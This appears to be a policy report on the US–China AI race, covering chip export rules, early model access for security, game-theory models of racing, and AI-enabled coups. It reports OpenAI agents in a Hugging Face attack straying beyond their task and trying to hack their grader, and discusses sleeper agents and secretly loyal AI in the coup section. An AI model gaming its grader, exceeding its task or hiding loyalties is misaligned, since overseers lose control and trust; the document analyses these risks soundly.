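A lead of a few per cent can amount to several months of progress. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the top American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the top Chinese one, a gap that Caixin Global (2026) presents as near parity. But on Epoch's scale, Fable 5 scored about 3 per cent higher than Kimi K3, and the frontier took more than four months to advance that far.

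Unreleased models could make the real lead longer or shorter than any of these figures. Suppose an American company finishes a model in June and releases it in September, while a Chinese company finishes an equal one in October and releases it in December. Going by release dates, the American lead is three months, but the real lead is four. If the Chinese company had finished in August instead, the real lead would be two. Much less is publicly known about unreleased Chinese models than about unreleased American ones.

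Three to five months is a reasonable estimate of the American lead in models on public sale at the end of 2026. A lead of eight months is plausible on difficult work that developers could not train for.

### Sixteen times the compute

The United States is much further ahead in compute than in models. In Epoch AI's 2025 count of known AI supercomputers, about three quarters of the computing power was in the United States and about 15 per cent was in China. The count covered only a fraction of the world's AI clusters and grouped them by location, not by who used them.

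A large lead in training compute has not produced an equally large lead in performance. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though this figure is speculative, and that training Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴. By these estimates, GPT-5 used about sixteen times as much compute but scored only about four points higher.

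Shortly before Kimi K3 appeared, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese companies had too little compute to reach the frontier. Moonshot, which has about 300 employees, then came close to it with Kimi K3. In The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, credits a talented team and strong research with making up for much of the shortage.

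Compute still limits what a company can do with a finished model, because every user's request needs chips too. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI and former government adviser, thinks Chinese companies publish their weights partly because they lack the chips to serve many customers themselves. If Ball is right, American chip controls have helped spread the open models that now compete with American ones.

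### How the lead leaks

Before November 2026, American law already required a licence to export advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to export them anywhere to a company with its own or its parent's headquarters in China. Chinese developers have several ways around these controls, two of which don't involve chips.

One way is smuggling, in which a company in a third country buys chips legally and passes them on to a buyer in China. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to tell how much smuggling matters. 140,000 chips would be enough for a frontier training cluster if they were all in one place, but smuggled chips rarely are.

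A Chinese company can also rent chips abroad. It pays a data centre in, say, Malaysia, sends its data over the internet and gets the trained model back, so the chips never enter China. Patel says this is easy and makes part of the export restrictions pointless. Until November the legal status of these rentals was unclear, because the Commerce Department had advised that selling computing capacity was a service and not an export.

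A developer can also train a model on a rival model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models through distillation. The White House had made similar accusations in July and hinted at sanctions.

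Distillation clearly happens, but there is reason to doubt that it explains most of China's progress. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, said it seemed impossible to explain Kimi K3's results through distillation alone. The newsletter Interconnects points to the market for training material as another channel. Leading American companies pay very large sums for new data sets and for practice environments where models can attempt realistic tasks. Close followers, often Chinese companies, later buy the same material at a steep discount. The House committee also found that American firms were helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models.

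Each leak needs a different policy remedy. Chip controls don't prevent distillation, and blocking fraudulent accounts doesn't stop chip rentals. China is also catching up partly through its researchers' own discoveries.

### The November 2026 chip rule

On 15 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule restricting the remote rental of advanced AI chips. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The announcement also states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this unusual remark as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

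Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are widely used for AI. The bureau rates a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is about 15,800.

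A limit of 760 H100s is less than one per cent of a 100,000-chip frontier cluster. At 40 per cent of their top speed, these chips would take more than fifty years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch estimates went into training Grok 4, an American model from 2025. But they could train a model like DeepSeek-V3, at 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, in a little over four months, or run about a dozen copies of Kimi K3 at 64 chips each. The limit is low enough to affect ordinary commercial customers as well as companies training frontier models.

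The rule counts all the computing power that such companies receive at one data centre, or at several that work as a unit. A customer might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres. That would be a poor way to train one large model but could work well for running many copies of a finished one.

The rule makes suppliers do much of the checking. If a foreign data centre does not give enough information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a violation. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days to get a licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the bureau will decide case by case and hasn't said what happens if an application is still pending after 90 days. Systems that only recommend products or content to users are exempt.

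The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to any buyer in five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau considers the risk of smuggling there higher than normal. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files monthly reports, so an American cloud company in Malaysia will get chips more easily than a Malaysian one.

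The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's system of separate limits for close allies, embargoed countries and everyone else. The bureau had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The new rule's restrictions depend mainly on who the customer is, and it drops the earlier controls on exporting some model weights. It is stricter on small orders, for which the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice the new limit without a licence, according to WilmerHale.

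It is too early to say whether the rule will lengthen the American lead. The rule was to take effect when published in the Federal Register, which Legal 500 expected on 19 November, and any effect on Chinese models would take months to appear. The rule may also face a challenge in court. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had backed a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau doubted it already had that power. Congress has not passed the bill.

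### What early access did for software security

The best evidence that a short lead is worth something comes from software security. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos model. Its named partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, all American. About forty other organisations that maintain important software also took part. Anthropic chose the first partners itself, but the US government has since claimed a say in who gets access.

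Anthropic announced at the start that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that developers had fully repaired fewer than one per cent of them. Finding flaws had become much faster, but people still had to confirm each report, write a fix and check that it broke nothing else.

A well-staffed organisation could move quickly. In a single release that April, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. A few weeks before, Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model that anyone could use, had found 22 in Firefox. If the two searches took similar effort, most of the benefit came from having the better model, but the Mythos search may have taken more, because a company launching a model has a strong reason to search hard.

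OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, and restricts its most capable security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved customers. In testing, the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That was about seven months after Mozilla's large round of repairs. Either Mythos had missed these flaws or newer code had introduced them. Either way, one head start was not enough to make the browser safe, and defenders will need another whenever a much better model appears.

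Repairs can also help attackers for a time, because anyone who studies a published fix can work out what the flaw was and attack users who have not yet installed the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, used Firefox fixes that developers had published but not yet shipped to users to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A head start therefore has to last long enough for developers to write repairs and for users to install them. A lead of four to seven months in hacking ability is probably enough for a browser that updates itself, but perhaps not for the understaffed organisations that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about.

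None of this shows how much harm Glasswing prevented. That depends on how many of the flaws attackers would have found and used if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April or had never built it. The damage attackers did over the summer would not settle the question, because nobody knows how much they would have done in either case. Records of which repaired flaws attackers later tried to use against computers without the update would help, because they would show which repairs mattered. The number of flaws found, which companies usually announce, is weak evidence of how much harm was prevented.

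Sometimes a slightly worse model is more useful than the best one, because safeguards stop the best one from doing the work. When OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, its defenders needed help that day and first tried closed American models. As @IT recounts, the safeguards on those models blocked the requests. Hugging Face instead used a Chinese open-weight model from the GLM family and fended off the attack.

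### Military and government use

The best-known military case is the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces had used Claude in the operation through Palantir, which supplies data software to the military. The public record does not show what Claude did or whether the raid would have gone differently without it. Claude was on public sale at the time, so any advantage from it probably came from connecting it to secret intelligence and a powerful army, which a rival could not get by buying a subscription.

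Governments have also benefited from early access by testing the models. For the July comparison with Kimi K3, the British and American institutes ran the leading American models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do, to measure the models' full capabilities. Such tests give the two governments an unusually direct measure of what attackers might soon be able to do with open models.

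### What companies pay to be a few months ahead

Most evidence on economic gains is about having AI, not having it first. Stanford's index, as Caixin Global summarises it, reports productivity gains of 14 to 50 per cent, along with a 20 per cent fall in entry-level jobs. A company in São Paulo that used the same tools could expect similar gains. To show that early access makes a country richer, researchers would have to compare similar firms that got the same model at different times. The June cut-off of foreign users created similar conditions, but it lasted less than three weeks, too short to show up in economic data.

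Prices roughly indicate how much customers value a few months of progress. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 cost $40 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of output, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max cost $4.50. Some customers evidently think the better model is worth nearly nine times as much. But the price per token can mislead, because some models use more tokens to finish a task. Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

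Customers seem to pay a high price for the best model on a minority of tasks and use something cheaper for the rest. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, closed models took 96 per cent of revenue between May and September 2025, as Tom's Hardware reports. But Chinese models' share of the text that businesses processed there rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in the first week of July 2026, according to a Swiss institute that @IT cites. The figures cover different periods, and OpenRouter's users are more willing than most to switch models.

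Being ahead is most valuable where one company's gain is another's loss. PYMNTS reports that the investment firms Jump Trading and Balyasny use Fable 5.2. A trading firm can profit from a slightly better model until its competitors have it too. Much of that profit comes from other traders, so the country as a whole gains far less than the firm does.

For most other work, RedMonk argues that a model only needs to be good enough, and it thinks open-weight models reached that level between April and July 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as capable as the best. The companies using them could have bought a better American model, but seem to have decided that it wasn't worth the extra money for much of their work.

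## Does racing for a lead make AI more dangerous?

Critics say the AI race raises the risk of accidents and war. They expect a developer that fears losing its place to skip safety work to save time, and its competitors to do the same to keep up. They also argue that if a lead in AI is worth as much as its advocates believe, a country about to lose the race has a strong reason to sabotage or bomb the winner's data centres. Defenders of the race answer that AI development is safer when a careful leader is far enough ahead to take its time than when the race is close.

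### How a close race strips out precautions

The best-known analysis of the accident problem, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is a game-theory model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is set at random. The team chooses only its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

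A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. When a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level s equals Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is enmity. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its average payoff is s(1 − e). The second team therefore does better by overtaking the leader when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which happens when the leader's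 safety level is above Δ/e.

Suppose full precautions would take ten months, so that a one-month lead is a Δ of 0.1, and enmity is at its maximum of 1. The leader would like to set its safety at 0.5. But the second team could then win by choosing just under 0.4, and it prefers a 40 per cent chance of success to the zero it gets from losing, so the leader has to cut its own precautions. The undercutting stops when the leader's safety reaches 0.1, because the second team could then draw level only by dropping every precaution. At that level, the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. With an eight-month lead, the undercutting stops at 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent.

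A four-month lead, about what the United States had over China in mid-2026, would give a 60 per cent chance of disaster on the same assumptions. But the ten months assumed for full precautions is an invented figure. If they took only four months, the same lead would leave enough time for all of them.

Under the formula, a wide lead is therefore safer than a close race. But a country could widen its lead and still make everyone less safe if it raised enmity in the process. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.8. If it widens the lead to 0.5 by measures that raise enmity to 1, its safety level falls to 0.5, and the risk of disaster rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Controls on chip exports could plausibly both widen the lead and raise enmity.

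Knowing more about one's rivals can also increase the danger. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability, including its own, and 67 per cent if both teams know both capabilities. Teams that know they are nearly level take the biggest risks. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 per cent.

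These percentages depend on strong assumptions, so they are not forecasts. One assumption is that only the first AI counts, but so far customers have bought models from several companies that are months apart. Another is that precautions always slow a team down, though a hospital may prefer a supplier that takes more of them. The teams are also assumed to play only once, with no regulator and no way to make an agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out a further assumption, that a disaster harms every team equally. If an accident mainly hurt the company that caused it, a trailing team would have less reason to take risks. The assumptions fit a disaster caused by an uncontrollable superintelligence much better than a leak of patient records.

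### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from the danger of war and try to make use of it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang had taken out the "AI War" advertisement two months earlier.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state close to building superintelligence threatens every other state, because it could either lose control of the system and endanger everyone or keep control and dominate the rest. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project, and could do so through spying, cyberattacks that covertly spoil a training run, or missile strikes on data centres. Because each superpower knows this, the paper argues, none should dare to make an open bid for dominance.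 It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claims that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. To keep the arrangement stable, the paper recommends that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

MAIM would still allow a country to lead. The same strategy recommends that the United States make advanced chips at home and adopt AI-enabled weapons. It rules out only an attempt at monopoly, but it is hard to tell when ordinary competition has turned into one. A missile launch is fairly easy to recognise, but a cluster training a superintelligence may look just like one training an AI office assistant. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting escalation thresholds and monitoring rival projects among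 the "wicked" problems, which have no clean technical solution.

MAIM also depends on sabotage working, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that it becomes unstable if AI projects can resist sabotage. A government that took the threat seriously would presumably bury its data centres or spread its training over many sites. Destroying a data centre also wouldn't destroy copies of the weights kept elsewhere. Chinese companies have come close to the best American models with far less computing power, so destroying a rival's largest cluster might delay the rival less than the attacker hoped.

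Another problem is that a state practising MAIM has to strike first, based on intelligence that may be wrong, whereas a nuclear power retaliates after an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. This suggests that a government may allow a rival's breakthrough because it fears a war more.

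The threat of sabotage did not visibly restrain anyone in 2026. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Xi Jinping, China's president, arrived in Washington for a state visit. China's government may not have believed that a decisive breakthrough was near, or it may have preferred to compete. Covert sabotage is possible, and the public would probably not hear of it.

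### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, the assumptions behind the race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is a terrible idea.

To gain a decisive advantage over China or Russia, the United States would need a way to defeat that country's nuclear deterrent. Either country would therefore see an American project to gain such an advantage as a threat to its existence. It might attack before the project was finished, perhaps with a limited strike that it hoped would not lead to full war. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to escape this danger. Its rivals might not understand what was at stake, but then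 there would be no race. The project might stay secret, but this is unlikely because it would need huge data centres. Or the rivals might think they could win, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time for caution.

Another danger of racing is losing control of the AI. The argument for racing depends on a sudden jump in capability, because other countries could keep pace with gradual progress and no one would get a decisive advantage. But a sudden jump would also leave researchers the least time to work out how to control the result, and a system that could overpower every army would be the worst one to lose control of. Even a controllable system, on this view, would give whoever ran it the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and might end the democracy that the race was supposed to defend.

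A government could accept all of this and still race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence. They see a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they hold back, which they consider just as bad as losing control. They therefore build it, because holding back looks riskier. Making China's restraint believable enough to bring the 20 per cent estimate below 10 would remove this reason to race.

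Katzke and Futerman think this is achievable because the two countries face a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. They illustrate it with made-up payoffs:

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
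| We hold back | 10 | 0 |
| We race | 2 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the other country holds back, restraint is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Restraint is better whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent, so inspections could miss a good deal of cheating and still be good enough to justify restraint.

That result depends on the payoff for racing alone, which the table sets at 2. If a sole winner could expect more than 10, the table would become a prisoner's dilemma and trust would not help. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches this bleaker conclusion with a different model, in which the competitors race however large the possible catastrophe is. This can happen partly because a shared catastrophe is just as bad for a country that held back as for the rival that caused it. The disagreement is mainly about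 whether a government thinks it can win *and* stay in control. Officials who are confident of both will put the payoff for racing alone well above 2.

Katzke and Futerman also assume that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. This was easier to believe in 2024. By 2026 the companies closest to automating AI research were also selling chatbots and programming tools, and they used the same kinds of data centre for the research and the products, so a treaty would have to cover their main business.

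The argument also does not refute much of the case for a lead, as Katzke and Futerman acknowledge, because a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Giving people who repair software a few months' head start does not threaten any country's nuclear deterrent. The trap applies to Aschenbrenner's version of the race, in which the goal is complete military dominance.

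### Using a lead to buy time

Advocates of a lead reply that one developer's restraint does not stop the others. They argue that if somebody is going to build very capable AI, it should be a careful developer with a lead of months or years. Unlike a developer level with its rivals, it can stop to test a model, postpone a release or replace a faulty training method without losing first place to someone more reckless. A wide lead also discourages the second team from taking risks, as in the race formula, and strengthens the leader's bargaining position.

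Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leader can set an example. He describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices had made them choose Anthropic. He writes that after a few did so, the other companies became much more interested in those practices. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field.

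Extra time helps only if researchers can use it, and Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this only recently became possible. In 2023, models could not deceive people or mount cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from a pause. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes that slowing down to gain another year or two for this work could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

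But a year or two is much longer than America's lead of three to five months. If only American companies slowed down by a year, Chinese companies would overtake them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that, to prevent this, Amodei would combine a slowdown with tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, and with better protection against the theft and distillation of models. His plan therefore needs a longer lead than the United States has, or China's agreement to slow down too.

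A more basic problem is that American companies can use a national lead for caution only if they slow down together. A company worries about its nearest competitor, and Anthropic's is in the same country. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article by Alberto, describes the frontier as dominated by Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic paused for four months because Moonshot was four months behind, OpenAI would pass it before Moonshot caught up.

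### Who slowed down in 2026?

Amodei's first essay, published on 12 September, asked for exactly that. Two things had persuaded him. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. And in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had gone after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet.

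His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, so they could check whether it was following its own safety rules. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

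Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators as well. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and that both Anthropic and Musk's xAI were then seeking investment for more capable systems. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more sharply critical, arguing that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that a slowdown agreed among the leaders would suit it well. Karpf accepts that competition for market share makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

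Some companies did give up time. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks for similar reasons, as Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports. Six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead, so the delay was a sacrifice if Anthropic would otherwise have used the time to move ahead, but it is far short of a year. In November, two months after calling for a slower pace, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which raised the record on Epoch's index at about twice the usual rate. Most of the work on it had probably been done before September.

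The American government did not want to slow down. "We're leading by at least a year, maybe a year and a half," Trump told reporters on 26 September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That is several times the measured lead. If he were right, the United States would have the margin that is supposed to allow caution. But Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes" and, because it was so far ahead, had no reason to open up to China. Three days later he said that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. In a poll that month, 55 per cent of Americans thought it would be good to slow AI development.

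On November 22nd OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they were better at monitoring their models. He wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of five means that the prediction is on average as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely options, so a lower number is better. Pachocki expects AI to help produce fundamental advances in training as early as 2027, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

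On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a broader proposal. Developers would limit how far AI may exceed human ability, raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improved, and prove that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the two cited the downsides of the September pause as a reason for common rules, under which a cautious company would not fall behind. The trust dilemma also exists between companies. OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards.

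Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* lists three omissions from OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people: where the first limit would lie, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures because the figures come from its internal code. Hours earlier, Amodei had published a rival plan that relies on law instead of an agreement among laboratories. Under his plan, public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release, and a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

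Both plans would make a company prove that its safety had improved before it crossed certain thresholds, and Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability, Diario TI reports. But Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company at its perplexity limit could presumably keep making its models more capable through such techniques. OpenAI has promised to publish its figures, but until developers agree on a limit, rivals may simply use them to learn how close they are. In the race model, that knowledge can increase the danger.

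### China's answer

Beijing's first response to the September proposals was hostile. On 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hinder sound global governance, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described Amodei's call as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

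This suspicion is understandable. Amodei was asking China to coordinate on safety while asking Washington to keep chips from it, and a slowdown that preserves the American lead would leave China in second place. Katzke and Futerman's table gives both countries a payoff of 10 for mutual restraint. If China valued that outcome at only 3 because it would be stuck behind, it would have to be more than 50 per cent sure of American restraint before holding back, instead of 11 per cent, and Trump was publicly promising that the United States would not hold back.

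Xi himself has been milder. At the White House in September, he said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two governments agreed there to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua, China's state news agency, confirmed the agreement in *Urgent* (2026). Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

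Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said one guardrail was that a human must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation. But he added that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and that America's technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An incident channel and a rule about military decisions could both make an accidental war less likely, but neither limits how fast a company may train its next model.

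Chinese laboratories did not slow their releases after September. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in November. The executives named in news reports as supporters of pacing all ran American companies or, in Demis Hassabis's case, the American-owned Google DeepMind. Chinese developers have less to gain from a pause than the companies ahead of them, and while they are short of chips, they may feel that the US government is already setting their pace.

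## How could exclusive access to AI let a few people escape democratic checks?

Merging the American AI companies into one national project would end the race between them, but it would also leave a handful of people in charge of the country's most capable AI. How worrying that is depends on what those people could do with it that presidents, generals and company bosses could not do before.

### Rulers need people who can refuse

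A president who wants to shut down the legislature needs soldiers to surround it, clerks to process the decrees and workers to keep essential services running. Any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. A chief executive who wants to break the law similarly depends on engineers and accountants. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its police, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and it cannot do too much harm to the part of the population that its soldiers come from.

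Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies rarely have them, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A colonel who thinks nobody else will join a coup has little reason to start one. A plotter with an army of machines would no longer depend on persuading soldiers to join.

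The report, published in April 2025, is about AI far more capable than anything available at the time. Such systems would be better than top human experts at weapons research, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could run robots that replace soldiers. AI may not gain all these abilities at once. Judging by how many software flaws Mythos found, AI's hacking ability is well ahead of its ability to replace soldiers.

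### Loyal AI, secretly loyal AI and exclusive access

The makers of an AI workforce could train it to put one leader's orders first. In one of Forethought's examples, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The president, as formal commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey presidential orders. The makers train them to follow both the president and the law without specifying which takes priority, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders. Nobody in this example has planned a coup, because leaders want obedient staff for everyday reasons and only later get the opportunity to misuse them.

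AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the law or its buyer while working for somebody else. Forethought considers the heads of AI companies the greatest danger, especially once AI does most of their companies' research. A company head could have current systems build the loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on to later systems, including one that an army buys. Researchers have already produced "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they have a chance to act on it. A laboratory demonstration is far short of a weapon that gets past military inspectors, but the inspectors would probably know less about AI than the company they were inspecting.

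Exclusive access to a much better model could help someone seize power even without robots. Suppose one politician had millions of copies of an outstanding strategist, lawyer and speechwriter, while everyone else had ordinary advisers. The politician might win by landslides, prosecute opponents under laws the state never had the staff to enforce, and remove the powers of the courts and legislature a few at a time. Political scientists call this democratic backsliding, and it has often happened without AI.

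Each of these advantages makes the others easier to get. A company head with an obedient AI workforce can order it to put hidden loyalties into the company's products, and exclusive access to the best model helps keep outsiders from finding them. A president with exclusive access to such a model can ask it how to get obedient systems into the army. Hidden loyalties can also widen the gap in access, because a secretly loyal model can do its best work for its owner and slightly worse work for everyone else.

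Forethought combines all three in a story set in 2030. The head of a single government AI project replaces its researchers with AI that answers only to him, and has it make all later systems secretly loyal to him. The armed forces adopt these systems, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, robots surround the White House on the project head's orders. The plot has many steps, and one suspicious auditor could stop it at several of them, but the project head has already replaced the researchers, who are best placed to notice the early steps.

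### How access could narrow

Forethought gives three reasons why the number of leading AI projects could shrink. Frontier models keep getting more expensive to build. A government could merge the companies for national security. And once AI can do AI research, the first company to have such AI may improve so quickly that the others cannot keep up.

Access could also narrow inside a company. Executives might restrict the newest model on security grounds, or claim most of the computing power for their own projects. Researchers keep their access today because they need it for their work. If AI took over that work, only a few senior people might still use the best system. Outsiders might not know how good that system was. When Forethought wrote, no rule required companies to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally.

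By December 2026 the field had not narrowed to one company, but there were more signs of narrowing around the strongest models. Anthropic at first gave Mythos to only about fifty organisations. It had a good defensive reason, and this was still far wider access than giving the model to one person, but an executive who wanted to limit access to a much smaller group could give the same reason.

A single national project would narrow access to advanced AI the most. With no competitors for customers, it would have less incentive to share its best systems. Nobody outside the project would know enough to check those systems for hidden loyalties, and the army and the civil service would both depend on one supplier. But in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with no rivals has no need to cut precautions, and Forethought accepts that a single project could spend more on safety and guard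 its weights better against theft. Forethought still argues that the risk of a coup is a reason not to centralise unless other dangers make it necessary.

### Five million workers or fifty billion

Forethought estimates that by 2030 one AI project could run between one million and ten billion copies of a system as capable as a human expert. Each copy can work 8,760 hours a year, while an average American works about 1,800, so each would do the work of almost five people. The project would then control the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion workers.

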